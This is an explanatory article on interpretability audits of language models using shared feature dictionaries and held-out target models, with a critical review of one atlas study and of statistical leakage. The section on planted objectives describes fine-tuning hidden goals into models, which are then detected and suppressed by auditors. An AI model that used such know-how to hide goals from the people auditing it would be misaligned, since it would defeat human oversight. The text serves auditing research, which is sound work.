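# Held-out models in interpretability audits: separating the models that supply the coordinates from the model that tests them

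## What the audit claims, and why the target is held out

In an interpretability audit, an auditor looks inside a trained language model for quantities that correlate with some behaviour, such as refusing a request or slanting a political answer. The auditor then changes those quantities while the model runs and checks whether the behaviour changes too. Most audits use one model throughout. Some recent ones use a group of models, the panel, to find and describe the quantities, and a separate model, the target, to test them. The central example is the Reference Feature Atlas. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) proposes it because auditors using earlier tools have to start from scratch with every new release.

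Keeping the target out of the panel guards against particular mistakes, so whether an audit needs to do it depends on what the audit claims.

### Activations, directions and dictionaries

A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called an activation. In the models that Wu and Che studied, which have seven to nine billion parameters, the list has 3,584 or 4,096 entries. We can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in this space is another list of the same length, which we can add to an activation or subtract from it. For example, an auditor might run a hundred sentences of praise and a hundred of complaint through the model, average the activations of each group, and subtract the complaint average from the praise average. The resulting direction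 points roughly from negative sentiment to positive.

That recipe only works for an auditor who already knows what to look for. A sparse autoencoder removes this requirement. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large stock, the dictionary:

h(x) ≈ z₁(x)·d₁ + z₂(x)·d₂ + z₃(x)·d₃ + …

Here h(x) is the activation at token x, dⱼ is direction number j, and zⱼ(x) is the amount of that direction at x. "Sparse" means that nearly all the amounts are zero at any one token; the common TopK variant keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Each numbered entry is a coordinate, also called a "feature", "latent" or "concept" in the literature. For example, one coordinate might be large right after a cardinal number and zero everywhere else. Nobody chooses this category in advance, since the training objective rewards only accurate reconstruction from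 few directions.

A shared dictionary does this for several models at once. Each model m keeps its own directions dₘⱼ, but the amounts are common to all of them:

hₘ(x) ≈ z₁(x)·dₘ₁ + z₂(x)·dₘ₂ + z₃(x)·dₘ₃ + …

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained such a dictionary on three image models. At each step they encoded the activations of one model, picked at random, and had each model's decoder rebuild that model's activations from the code. The dictionary included coordinates for the colour yellow and for dogs' faces that fired in all three models. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, mapped several language models into a common space, then trained a sparse autoencoder there, and also found similar coordinates across models. The texts that most strongly activated coordinate 19604 ended in a number word in Llama, SmolLM2 and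 OLMo. For coordinate 19353, the last words were "Pakistani", "Swedish" and "Egyptian".

### What a panel supplies

Suppose the auditor instead trains a separate dictionary for each of five models. Coordinate 812 in one dictionary has no relation to coordinate 812 in another, because the numbering is arbitrary. Pairing up the entries afterwards would not fully solve this, because the dictionaries also differ in content. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed between training runs. For a dictionary of 131,000 entries on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the entries recurred across seeds. So when two models' dictionaries disagree, the cause may be random variation between training runs rather than a difference between the models.

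The 30% figure needs some qualification. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the entries that do recur carry most of what matters for reconstruction and prediction. The others have little effect individually and respond mostly to rare surface forms. Together, these other entries span structure that recurs across runs, though each run divides it differently. The results are reassuring about dictionaries as summaries of a model, but they don't help an auditor make a claim about one particular coordinate in two models, because that requires the structure to be divided the same way in both.

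Joint training makes the same selection, because a joint objective favours what all the models have in common. A panel's dictionary therefore captures only some of what its members contain. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on four language models of about a billion parameters each. Its coordinates were 1.8 times as strongly correlated across models as the entries of separate dictionaries paired up after training. But when Thasarathan and colleagues compared their shared dictionary with separately trained ones, they found close counterparts for only 23% to 38% of the entries, depending on the model.

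A panel gives the auditor a fixed numbering of coordinates, a description of each coordinate that has to be written only once, and a baseline for what is ordinary among the panel's members. Wu and Che call a dictionary with these an atlas. To attach a new target, the auditor runs the same text through the panel and the target, keeps the atlas frozen, and fits a linear map, the target decoder, which gives every coordinate a direction in the target. That direction is the one that best predicts the target's activations from the panel's code. Testing whether it also controls anything the target does requires an intervention.

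### Steering and ablation

Wu and Che use the two standard interventions. Writing t for the target, ablation subtracts the coordinate's contribution:

hₜ(x) ← hₜ(x) − zⱼ(x)·dₜⱼ

Steering adds a multiple of the direction, with a strength γ that the auditor sets:

hₜ(x) ← hₜ(x) + γ·dₜⱼ

If zⱼ(x) is 3 at some token, ablation subtracts three times the direction there, and it does nothing at tokens where zⱼ(x) is zero. Steering with γ = 3 adds three times the direction at every token where the auditor applies it, whatever the value of zⱼ(x). A negative γ subtracts a multiple of the direction instead.

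In the atlas version, the target has a decoder but no encoder, so zⱼ(x) comes from the panel's activations on the same text. Ablation therefore removes what the panel's code predicts the target contains, which may be more or less than it actually contains. Where the panel's code for that coordinate is zero, ablation removes nothing, even if the target represents the concept strongly. So an ablation with no effect is weak evidence that the target doesn't use the direction.

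*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causality in interpretability, sorts evidence about cause using the ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung holds associations, such as a coordinate that tends to be active when the model refuses. The middle rung holds interventions, such as changing the coordinate and finding that the refusal rate changes over a set of prompts. The highest rung holds counterfactuals, which concern a single case, such as the claim that the model would have refused a particular prompt if the coordinate had been different. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next rung up.

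Steering and ablation both belong on the middle rung. Successful steering shows that intervening on the direction can change the behaviour under the tested conditions. It does not show that the model uses that direction without intervention, since the direction may mix several concepts or work through a shortcut that the model's ordinary computation never takes. Ablation is closer to a test of that ordinary computation because it removes a contribution estimated to be already present. If the behaviour then becomes rarer, and removing another direction of equal size does not affect it, the output depended on that contribution on average over those prompts. Other pathways may still be able to produce the same behaviour, and Joshi and colleagues reserve the word "necessary" for the counterfactual rung. Published work often blurs this distinction. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in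 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half can be read as stronger than the method behind them supports.

### Three claims that an audit can make

The weakest claim is that a coordinate controls the model being tested. Supporting it requires intervening on that model and comparing the effect with that of control directions. The model need not have been held out when the dictionary was trained, so an effect on Mistral supports the claim even if Mistral was used to define the coordinate. The test prompts, however, must not have been used to choose the coordinate, because an auditor who picks the one that happened to work best on those prompts will overstate its effect.

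A coordinate can detect a concept reliably without producing it when steered. Ognev and colleagues labelled 90 shared coordinates separately from each model's own texts, and for 88 of them the labels named the same concept in all four models. They then steered twelve labelled coordinates in each model while a jury of language models, blind to the conditions, scored the output. At a strength equal to the coordinate's own strong activations, the concept appeared 16 to 22 percentage points more often on average, while random directions of matched size stayed within 4 points of the baseline. The effect varied by coordinate. At twice that strength, a coordinate for geological strata worked in all four models, but coordinates for month names and for the years in citations worked in none at any strength.

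The second claim is that the coordinate controls other models too. This claim makes a reusable dictionary worth having, because an auditor wants to rely on the same dictionary when the next model is released. Ognev and colleagues report steering results for the four models that trained the dictionary, which establish the first claim for each of them. The second claim remains open, since the coordinates exist partly because they served those same four models. The natural way to test it is on a fifth model that had no influence on which coordinates exist, what they mean or which of them are tried. One such model is still only one case, but it bears directly on the second claim.

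The third claim is that this target contains something the panel lacks. Wu and Che investigate it with a residual channel, a second dictionary trained on the part of the target's activations that the atlas fails to reconstruct. For this to work, they must keep the target out of the atlas's training. Otherwise the atlas would use some of its coordinates to represent whatever is peculiar to the target, which would then no longer appear in the residual.

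Exclusivity can also be tested without a held-out target. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained one dictionary on Llama and Qwen together, reserving some coordinates for reconstructing only Llama, some for only Qwen, and the rest for both. Among the Qwen coordinates they found one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, and among the Llama coordinates one for American exceptionalism. To check exclusivity, they trained a linear map directly between the two models, outside the dictionary, and used it to translate each direction from one model to the other. They then steered both models and had a third model rate how similar the results were. They counted a direction as exclusive if its effect did not transfer. The third claim therefore always needs a comparison with other models, but only some methods of comparison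 need the target to be absent from training.

Neither method quite establishes that a model lacks a feature. On synthetic data with known answers, the divided dictionary recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts than an ordinary shared one, but it generally also produced more false alarms. For the residual, Wu and Che treat "panel-uncovered" and "panel-unreconstructed" as interchangeable, but only the second follows from the construction. Their atlases left between 31% and 53% of the activation variance unexplained even in the panel's own members, so a feature in the target's residual may be one that the atlas also reconstructs badly in the panel. Showing that the panel lacks the feature would require looking for it in the panel's residuals as well.

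### The stages of an audit

An audit with a panel and a target runs through six stages.

1. Train the dictionary. The auditor runs a large body of text through the panel and fits the encoder and one decoder per panel member.
2. Describe the coordinates. For each one the auditor collects the passages with the highest values and has a language model propose a description, which remains a hypothesis.
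3. Attach the target. The auditor runs neutral text, ordinary text chosen without regard to the behaviour under audit, through panel and target, and fits the target decoder.
4. Choose coordinates. Usually the auditor contrasts prompts that bring out the behaviour with prompts that do not, and ranks the coordinates by the difference.
5. Set the strength. This includes deciding at which tokens to intervene.
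6. Test. The auditor intervenes on the target, with control directions for comparison, and measures the behaviour.

A model can be held out of some of these stages and take part in others, and so can a set of prompts. The three claims differ in what they demand:

| Claim | Stages the target must stay out of | Stages the test prompts must stay out of |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinate controls this model | none | 4 and 5 |
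| The coordinate controls other models too | 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 1 to 5 |
| The target contains something the panel lacks | 1, if the evidence is a residual; none for a divided dictionary | 4 and 5, if an intervention is part of the evidence |

Whatever the audit claims, stage 3 must use the target, because finding a direction to steer along in the target requires its activations. The term "held out" therefore conveys little on its own. Wu and Che's held-out targets were not used to train the atlas, but they played a large part in fitting the target decoder. Ognev and colleagues use the term in two senses within one paper. Their held-out reconstruction scores are for new text in models that were all used to train the dictionary, while their held-out models were not used to train it.

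Kim and colleagues did not use OLMo to train their sparse autoencoder, but they had already screened it for compatibility. Before any training, they fitted a linear map from each candidate model's activations to those of Llama-3.2-3B, and kept the models for which the map identified the matching text among 4,096 more than half the time. Every candidate scored either 90% or higher or 5% or lower, and OLMo was among those that passed. Once attached, it shared about as many active coordinates with the original four models as they shared with one another. Kim and colleagues disclose that they restrict themselves to compatible models. Their result therefore applies to models that pass such a screen, and an auditor facing a new release does not know beforehand whether it will pass.

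## A worked case: the Reference Feature Atlas and its two held-out targets

Wu and Che used five instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-7B. They trained two atlases, each on a panel of four models, with the fifth held out as the target. Atlas A holds out Mistral, and Atlas B holds out Qwen. The two panels therefore share Llama, Gemma and OLMo, and each target helps define the coordinates used to audit the other.

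The atlases are separate dictionaries, so their numbering is unrelated. Coordinate 60332 of Atlas A responds to requests about phishing, secret tracking and spreading rumours. A similar coordinate in Atlas B, 53858, responds to requests about sabotage and password cracking. Wu and Che therefore never compare coordinate numbers across the two atlases. They also attached the targets and measured reconstruction on documents they had not used to train the atlases.

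### Training an atlas

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design that Wu and Che use. A crosscoder is a shared dictionary whose encoder takes activations from all its sources as input at once. The sources can be the layers of a single model or, as here, several models.

The encoder E takes the activations of the four panel members on the same piece of text and produces a list of 65,536 amounts, one per coordinate:

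z(x) = E(h₁(x), h₂(x), h₃(x), h₄(x))

With the directions dₘⱼ of panel member m as the columns of a matrix Dₘ, the reconstruction of that member's activation is:

ĥₘ(x) = Dₘ z(x)

Training minimises the sum of the four models' FVU, the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVUₘ = Σₓ ‖hₘ(x) − ĥₘ(x)‖² / Σₓ ‖hₘ(x) − mean of hₘ‖²

Dividing by the variance keeps a model with large activations from dominating the sum. An untrained dictionary explains almost none of the variance, so the loss starts at about 4. It fell to 0.60 for Atlas A and 0.75 for Atlas B over 150 million tokens.

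Lindsey and colleagues kept the code sparse with a penalty on the amounts. Wu and Che use a variant of TopK that keeps the largest amounts across a whole batch of tokens, and they suggest a budget of 100 to 200 active coordinates per token. They prefer this variant because the penalty can make a coordinate look specific to one model when it is not.

The joint encoder requires an auditor to run all four panel members on every text, even when the question concerns only the target. The models also split text into tokens differently, so the auditor must first match up their token positions.

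The idea of expressing a new model in labelled coordinates predates Wu and Che's work. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) describes a method that uses shared input text to map a model's activations into a labelled space, the "Concept Atlas", and then steers the model along concepts chosen there. Wu and Che combine this kind of mapping with a jointly trained panel and a separate analysis of what the map leaves out.

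### Fitting the target decoder

To attach a target t, Wu and Che freeze the encoder and fit one new matrix by ridge regression:

Dₜ = the D that minimises Σₓ ‖hₜ(x) − D z(x)‖² + λ‖D‖²

The first term is the squared error of the prediction. The second penalises long directions, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Wu and Che choose λ by trying a range of values and keeping the one that predicts best on separate neutral text.

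For the Mistral targets with planted objectives, described below, the fit used 300 neutral documents, which gave 52,622 matched token pairs. The decoder has 65,536 unknowns for each entry of the target's activation, so there are fewer equations than unknowns. Ordinary least squares then has infinitely many solutions that fit the data perfectly, and the ridge penalty makes the answer unique by favouring short directions (Hastie, 2020, *Ridge Regularization*). The directions in this experiment therefore depend partly on the penalty, for which Wu and Che's procedure selected λ = 1000.

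Ridge regression, a standard remedy here, can predict well overall without finding a good direction for each coordinate. A coordinate that never fires in the 300 documents gets a direction of length zero, so steering along it does nothing. Two coordinates that always take the same value get the same direction, and ridge regression pulls the directions of correlated coordinates towards each other. The decoder may therefore fail to separate two concepts that tend to appear together in ordinary text.

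Rare coordinates also get short directions. If a coordinate's values are uncorrelated with all the others, ridge regression multiplies its least-squares direction by S/(S + λ), where S is the sum of its squared values over the attachment text. Suppose the coordinate takes the value 3 whenever it fires. If it fires on ten tokens, S is 90 and the direction keeps about 8% of its length, compared with 90% if it fires on a thousand tokens and S is 9,000. The actual values depend on how the auditor scales the activations, but rarer coordinates lose more of their length at any scale.

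This affects one use that Wu and Che propose for the atlas. For each coordinate, they record its decoder support, which is the length of its direction in each model relative to that model's median. They suggest that if the panel consisted of vetted safe models, weak support for a safety coordinate in the target could indicate a missing or altered safety mechanism. It could also mean that the attachment text rarely touched on the subject. In the published examples for Mistral, two safety coordinates have support of 0.49 and 0.60, close to the 0.53 and 0.51 of two coordinates for ordinary subjects, so they show no such shrinkage. The examples show little else about safety. Qwen has the lowest support of the five models on all four coordinates, including one for robots and futuristic machines, so its low values on the safety coordinates probably reflect something general about the model.

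### Steering refusal with atlas coordinates

Wu and Che tested the atlas coordinates on refusal. They took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public dataset, and added to each the opening of either a refusal or a compliant answer. They then ranked the coordinates by how much their values differed between the two versions. The values come from the panel's code, so this ranking uses no activations from the target.

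The researchers summed the target decoder's directions for the top one, five or ten coordinates and added a multiple of the sum to the target's activations at the prompt tokens. The target then wrote 64 tokens, and an answer counted as a refusal if it matched one of a list of stock phrases. With ten coordinates, the refusal rate rose from 0.28 to 0.58 on Mistral and from 0.74 to 0.98 on Qwen. Neither target refused any of 100 benign prompts under the same steering.

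This experiment comes closest to testing whether atlas coordinates control a model outside the panel. Wu and Che did not use the target to train the atlas or rank the coordinates, and they fitted its decoder on neutral text. The experiment's main weakness is that they ranked the coordinates on the same harmful requests they used for the test.

The size of the effect also needs careful reading, because the two models had different room to change. Qwen already refused 74 requests without steering, so steering could add at most 26 refusals, and it added 24. On Mistral it added 30 out of a possible 72. Qwen responded strongly even though its activations fit the atlas much less well than Mistral's, so a poor overall fit does not rule out control of a particular behaviour. Wu and Che say that the findings are tied to small, named coordinates, but the headline figures come from ten coordinates added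 together.

The results on benign prompts show that the steering did not simply make the models refuse everything. However, Wu and Che report no comparison with other directions of the same size, so the experiment does not show that these ten directions are special. They present it as an auxiliary check, and the paper's main results come from the residual channel.

### The residual channel

The residual, the part of the target's activation that the atlas misses, is:

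rₜ(x) = hₜ(x) − Dₜ z(x)

Wu and Che gave each residual dictionary its own encoder and its own numbering. They trained two kinds, one to look for planted objectives and one to look for political framing:

| | Planted objectives | Political framing |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The target's answers to audit and control prompts | Neutral web text |
| Token positions | 17,056 for Mistral with one objective; similar for the others | About 870,000 for Mistral, 2.0 million for Qwen |
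| Coordinates | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Active per token | 16 | 32 |

In both cases the dictionary learns from the target's own activations, so an intervention along a residual coordinate can show only that the coordinate controls that target. The intervention does not test a held-out model, although Wu and Che call Mistral and Qwen held-out throughout.

It is unclear how much of the target ends up in the residual. In the main results, Mistral has an FVU of 0.59, so the atlas misses 59% of the variance. In the appendix, Mistral with a planted objective has an FVU of 0.117 on held-out neutral text. The paper does not explain the difference, and planting an objective that the panel lacks should, if anything, make the fit worse.

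The two figures may use different averages. The main table reports FVU "per dimension", which suggests that every entry of the activation counts equally. A pooled FVU divides the total error by the total variance, so the entries that vary most affect the result most. Suppose an activation has two entries, with variances 99 and 1, and the dictionary fails to explain 5% of the first variance and 90% of the second. The pooled FVU is about 0.06, while the per-dimension average is about 0.48.

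The training loss is consistent with this explanation. Atlas B's final training loss was 0.75 for four models, or about 0.19 each, while the main table lists the same models at between 0.31 and 0.41. But even if 0.117 is a pooled figure, it is surprisingly low. The four panel members of Atlas A have an average training loss of 0.15, and a model left out of the panel should not normally fit better than they do.

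How to interpret the residual depends on which figure is right. If the atlas misses only 12% of the variance, the residual dictionary works on a small remainder with most common structure removed. If it misses 59%, the remainder still contains much ordinary content. The ridge fit also leaves some ordinary content in the residual, because coordinates that rarely fire in the 300 neutral documents get short directions. Coordinates for desserts, for example, may rarely fire in those documents. When the target later writes about desserts, some content that the panel also represents will then remain in the residual.

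### Planted objectives

Wu and Che tested the residual channel against a known answer by planting three objectives in each target with LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model by training a small set of additional weights. The objectives were to promote a fictional dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, argue for Ptolemy's epicycles, and insert advocacy for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The modified targets expressed their objectives on all audit prompts and none of the benign controls.

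For each modified target, Wu and Che fitted a new decoder on neutral text, collected the target's answers to audit and control prompts, and trained a residual dictionary on those transcripts. They ranked the dictionary's coordinates by the difference in average value between audit and control transcripts. They used three random seeds per target, each with a different set of prompts. In all six runs, the mean rank of the coordinates for the three planted objectives was 1, so the objective's coordinate ranked first in all eighteen cases. The passages that most strongly activated the top coordinate for the dessert brand included "Consider Lunaria Mousse" and "signature mousse cakes".

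This result shows that an auditor can locate a known behaviour inside the model, but is weaker evidence that one could discover a hidden behaviour. The ranking depends on one set of prompts that brings out the objective and another that does not, and anyone with those prompts could find the mousse by reading the answers.

Wu and Che then tried to suppress the objectives. They combined the directions of the six top-ranked coordinates and added a negative multiple of the result at every step of generation. Averaged over all objectives and both targets, the rate at which the objective appeared fell from 1.000 to 0.588 at a multiple of −14, to 0.050 at −15 and to zero at −16. When they intervened only while the model was reading the prompt, the rate stayed at 1.000 even at −64. They made the same comparison for political framing and concluded that the mechanism is expressed during generation.

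A simpler explanation also fits these results. The dictionary learned from answers that contain the brand's name, so its top directions may represent the words themselves. Subtracting those directions at every step could stop the model from writing the words without affecting whatever leads it to promote the brand.

The control prompts provide little evidence for choosing between these explanations. The planted objectives never appeared in answers to these prompts before the intervention, so suppression could not have lowered their rate. To detect side effects, Wu and Che would have had to measure answer quality. They acknowledge that interventions during generation can make answers generic, and describe the result as diagnostic rather than a finished way to remove the behaviour.

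Planted objectives may also be easier to find than objectives that arise in ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, some of them versions of Qwen2.5-7B, with their originals. The researchers averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens of random web text. Although this text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, the difference indicated what the fine-tuning was about, and steering with it produced text that resembled the fine-tuning data. A language-model agent given these results identified the broad objective more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

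The traces mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, which suggests the traces come from overfitting to a single theme. Wu and Che's objectives are similarly narrow, and they describe their test as a synthetic benchmark, so their perfect score may overstate how well the residual channel would do on a natural objective.

### The two baselines

On Mistral, Wu and Che compared the residual channel with an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the modified target alone and a crosscoder trained on the modified target and Llama. In the crosscoder, they treated a coordinate as specific to the target if its direction was much longer in the target than in Llama. Over three runs of each method, the best-ranked coordinate related to the objective had a mean rank of 12 (standard deviation 6) in the sparse autoencoder and 9 (standard deviation 5) in the crosscoder.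 Wu and Che did not train these baselines on Qwen.

Neither baseline recovers the objective as the top-ranked coordinate, as the paper's abstract states, but a rank of 9 or 12 out of thousands is still high. An auditor who read the first twenty or so entries would usually find the objective. The baselines' top six coordinates also separated audit transcripts from controls slightly more sharply than the residual's did, with median ratios of average activation of 9.7 and 10.7, against 8.5 for the residual. Those coordinates evidently picked up some other difference between the two sets of transcripts.

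Wu and Che attribute the better ranking to the subtraction. They argue that once the atlas has accounted for shared vocabulary and usual assistant phrasing, the planted mechanism has less competition for its own coordinate. But the training data may also differ. The residual dictionary learned only from a few hundred transcripts, and in the Mistral dessert case 59% of the token positions came from audit prompts. The baselines trained on 400 million tokens. Wu and Che describe the data as identical, but the 17,056 positions in the dessert case would have to repeat more than 23,000 times to reach 400 million.

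If the baselines were trained mostly on general text, their training data contained few examples of the planted objective, which alone could explain their lower ranking. Training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the same few hundred transcripts, without the subtraction, would show how much the atlas contributes. Comparing each modified target directly with its original would also help, since such differences can be easy to interpret.

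The crosscoder baseline has another weakness. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that coordinates exclusive to one model are hard to interpret because they tend to fire often and respond to several unrelated things. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's divided dictionary, a coordinate reserved for one model has a direction of exactly zero length in the other. In the ordinary crosscoder they trained on Llama and Qwen, even the 500 coordinates most specific to Llama had, on average, 11% of their combined direction length in Qwen. The divided dictionary would have been a stronger baseline, but Wu and Che do not compare against it, although it was published five months before their paper.

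The residual channel takes less work to apply to a new target. It requires a ridge fit and a few hundred transcripts, while each baseline requires training on 400 million tokens. This comparison leaves out the compute needed to train the atlas, which an auditor trains once and can reuse for many targets.

### Political framing in Qwen

For the political audit, Wu and Che trained residual dictionaries on neutral text. Mistral's dictionary ended up with 2,939 coordinates in use and Qwen's with 6,723. They link Qwen's larger number to its greater distance from its panel. But Qwen's dictionary was trained on more than twice as many distinct token positions, which could have contributed to the difference.

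They then ranked coordinates by the contrast between 96 transcripts on political subjects and 96 neutral ones. The atlas coordinates for both targets covered much the same subjects, such as public order, civil liberties, media regulation and elections. The residuals differed more. Mistral's included denying protest permits on grounds of public order and treating sanctions as diplomatic pressure. Qwen's included emergency powers, suspending media during unrest, and law-and-order arguments that give less weight to individual rights.

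Wu and Che tested the Qwen cluster by measuring how often Qwen declined to engage with a political question and how often it justified its answer on a social issue by law and order rather than by individual rights. For each measure, they sampled 50 answers to each of 20 prompts. Suppressing the combined direction of the top six coordinates lowered the refusal rate from 1.00 to 0.64 and the law-and-order rate from 1.00 to 0.42. Performance on 100 prompts about mathematics, code, recipes and weather hardly changed.

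The authors place several limits on this finding. They claim it only for Qwen relative to four models trained in the West, and note that a panel including models more closely related to Qwen might capture the same framing. They found no political prompts on which Qwen started out neutral, so the result applies only to the kind of prompts they tested. An automated rubric scored the answers, without human annotators. Nobody planted this framing, so there is no known answer to check the method against.

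The design also limits the causal claim. Both rates were at their maximum, so any disturbance that changed Qwen's political answers could only lower the rates. The controls show that Qwen could still do mathematics and write recipes, but they do not show whether the direction is specific to this framing or concerns political text in general.

Jiralerspong and Bricken ran some of the missing checks on a newer model, Qwen3-8B. Across 30 prompts, steering their Communist Party coordinate in one direction made answers align more with the party's narratives, and steering it in the other made them align less. The translated direction had almost no effect in Llama. When they steered Qwen on prompts about other countries, it wrote about the Chinese Communist Party, which suggests that the coordinate is about China specifically rather than propaganda in general. The coordinate also recurred when they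 changed the random seed and the number of reserved coordinates.

These results make it more plausible that Qwen models contain political directions that some Western models lack. They do not confirm Wu and Che's cluster, which comes from an older Qwen and concerns law and order more broadly. Jiralerspong and Bricken limit their claim to how the models represent the concept. Llama may well represent the party's narratives too, but they found no direction in Llama that corresponds linearly to the one in Qwen.

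## How leakage inflates an apparent causal effect

In the refusal experiment, Wu and Che ranked the coordinates without the targets, but used the same hundred requests for both the ranking and the test. How much such an overlap can distort a result depends on what the measured effect consists of.

### Four parts of a measured effect

Suppose an auditor steers model m along coordinate j and measures how much the behaviour changes on a set of prompts p. We can write the result as a sum of four parts:

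effect = cⱼ + sⱼₘ + qⱼₚ + eⱼₘₚ

Here c is common to all models, s is specific to model m, q comes from the prompts and is the same in every model, and e is the remainder.

Suppose steering raises Mistral's refusal rate by 30 percentage points, and the auditor sees only this total. Ten of those points might appear in any model on any harmful requests. Eight might come from a peculiarity of Mistral's training. Seven might arise because many of these requests mention weapons, and the coordinate works especially well on such requests in every model. The last five might be luck.

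Repeating the test does not necessarily remove the luck. Wu and Che had the targets generate each answer greedily, always taking the most probable next token, so a second run on the same prompts would produce the same answers. If Mistral happens to react unusually to these hundred requests, it will do so again, and the auditor may mistake the repeated result for confirmation.

### What choosing the best coordinate does

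Suppose the auditor measures many coordinates in every panel model, averages each coordinate's effect over the panel, and keeps the one with the highest average. The auditor wants a coordinate with a large common part, but a coordinate can also have the highest average because it suits the panel's models or the prompts, or by luck.

If the four parts are independent and normally distributed, each part's expected share of the winner's average equals its share of the variance of the averages.

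Here is an illustration with made-up numbers. There are 1,000 independent coordinates and four panel models. The common part is zero for every coordinate, so there is nothing to find that would carry over to other models. The standard deviation is 1 for the model-specific part, 0.5 for the prompt part and 0.5 for the noise. Averaging over four models divides the variance of the model-specific part and the noise by four. It leaves the prompt part untouched, because all four models share it. The variance of the averages is therefore:

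1²/4 + 0.5² + 0.5²/4 = 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.0625 = 0.5625

The standard deviation is the square root of 0.5625, which is 0.75. The largest of 1,000 normal draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected average is 3.24 × 0.75 = 2.43. The model-specific part makes up 0.25/0.5625 of that, or 1.08. The prompt part makes up another 1.08, and the noise makes up the remaining 0.27.

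What the auditor then sees in the target depends on which of these parts the test repeats:

| Expected effect of the winner | Same prompts as in the selection | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Target in the panel | 2.43 | 1.08 |
| Target held out | 1.08 | 0 |

The 1.08 for a panel member on new prompts is a real effect in that model. The auditor has found a coordinate that happens to work well in these four models, and it would work in them again. It is correct to claim that the coordinate controls this model, but wrong to expect the same in a fifth model, where the expected effect is zero.

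The 1.08 for a held-out target on the old prompts is just as large, but only because the two parts happen to contribute equally here. It arises because the auditor picked a coordinate that suits those prompts in every model, though nothing specific to the target influenced the choice. The effect disappears with new prompts. Removing both sources of inflation therefore requires both a held-out target and new prompts.

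If the common part instead has a standard deviation of 0.5, there is a transferable effect to find. The expected effect rises from 0 to 0.90 in a held-out target on new prompts, and from 2.43 to 2.92 in a panel member on the old prompts. The test with both kinds of leakage therefore gives a large effect whether or not any effect transfers, and when one does, the test overstates its size more than threefold. A single clean test would not show whether an effect transfers, because a target's model-specific part varies by more than 0.90, but an average over several held-out targets would.

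#### Larger panels and more candidates

A larger panel reduces one of the two problems but worsens the other. With 16 models instead of four, and again no common part, the winner's expected effect in a panel member on new prompts falls from 1.08 to 0.35, but its expected effect in a held-out target on the old prompts rises from 1.08 to 1.41. Averaging over more models cancels more of what is specific to each, so the prompts account for more of the winner's lead. If an auditor keeps reusing the same prompts, coordinates will appear to transfer better as the panel grows.

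At the opposite extreme, an audit chooses the coordinate on the target alone. The chosen coordinate's expected effect is then 3.97 on the old prompts and 2.65 on new ones, so the old prompts overstate the effect by half. For a claim about that one model, choosing on the target is still better than choosing on a panel, because the auditor is looking for what is specific to that model.

Inflation also grows with the number of candidates, but slowly. The largest of 65,536 normal draws, one for each coordinate in an atlas, lies about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.24 for 1,000 draws. Real coordinates are not independent, and many never fire on the prompts, so the effective number of candidates is smaller. Taking the top ten instead of the single best does not help much. With 1,000 candidates, their average still exceeds the mean by about 2.0 in the original illustration.

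The zero for a held-out target on new prompts also depends on the assumption that what is specific to the target is unrelated to what is specific to the panel's members.

### When the ranking does not use the effect itself

The illustration assumes that the auditor ranks coordinates by the effect of steering. Wu and Che instead ranked them by how much each coordinate's value differs between refusals and compliant answers. This takes less compute, but the difference may not match the coordinate's effect under steering.

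Ranking by such a stand-in weakens the inflation. With 1,000 candidates, the part of the effect that the prompts contribute to the winner is on average:

3.24 × r × (standard deviation of the prompt part)

where r is the correlation between that part and the ranking score. In the illustration r is 0.67, which gives the 1.08 above. If the ranking score were only loosely related to the prompt part, with a correlation of 0.2, the contribution would be 0.32.

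The published results are not enough to determine r. In the refusal experiment, the overlap in prompts probably inflated the effect less than ranking by steering results on the same requests would have. The model-specific part should not have contributed to the inflation, since the ranking used only the panel's activations. When a target is in the panel, the same formula applies to that part, with that part's standard deviation and its correlation with the ranking score.

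*Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization* examined which human brain regions become connected during memory recall. The study analysed the whole brain rather than only the regions that were more active during recall than during arithmetic, and the regions with the largest increases in activity were almost absent from the networks it found. In an audit, ranking coordinates by activation can also miss the ones that matter, which is a separate problem from inflation.

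### The same error in neuroscience

Neuroscientists faced this problem before interpretability was a field. They record from thousands of places at many moments and have to decide which to analyse. *Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization* cites Kriegeskorte and colleagues for the warning against "double dipping", or circular analysis, which is using the same data to select what to test and then to test it.

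*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example that doesn't depend on picking the best region or coordinate. Researchers measure the firing rates of a population of neurons before and after a manipulation and find no overall difference. They then split the neurons by their initial activity, and the manipulation appears to raise the firing of those that began low. Some of those neurons began low only by chance, and on a second measurement they would have moved back towards their usual rate without any manipulation.

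An auditor can make the same mistake by choosing prompts that a model rarely refuses, steering towards refusal, and measuring the rise in refusals on those prompts. If the model samples its answers, some of the prompts will have had a low refusal rate by chance, and the model will refuse them more often on a second run even at a steering strength of zero.

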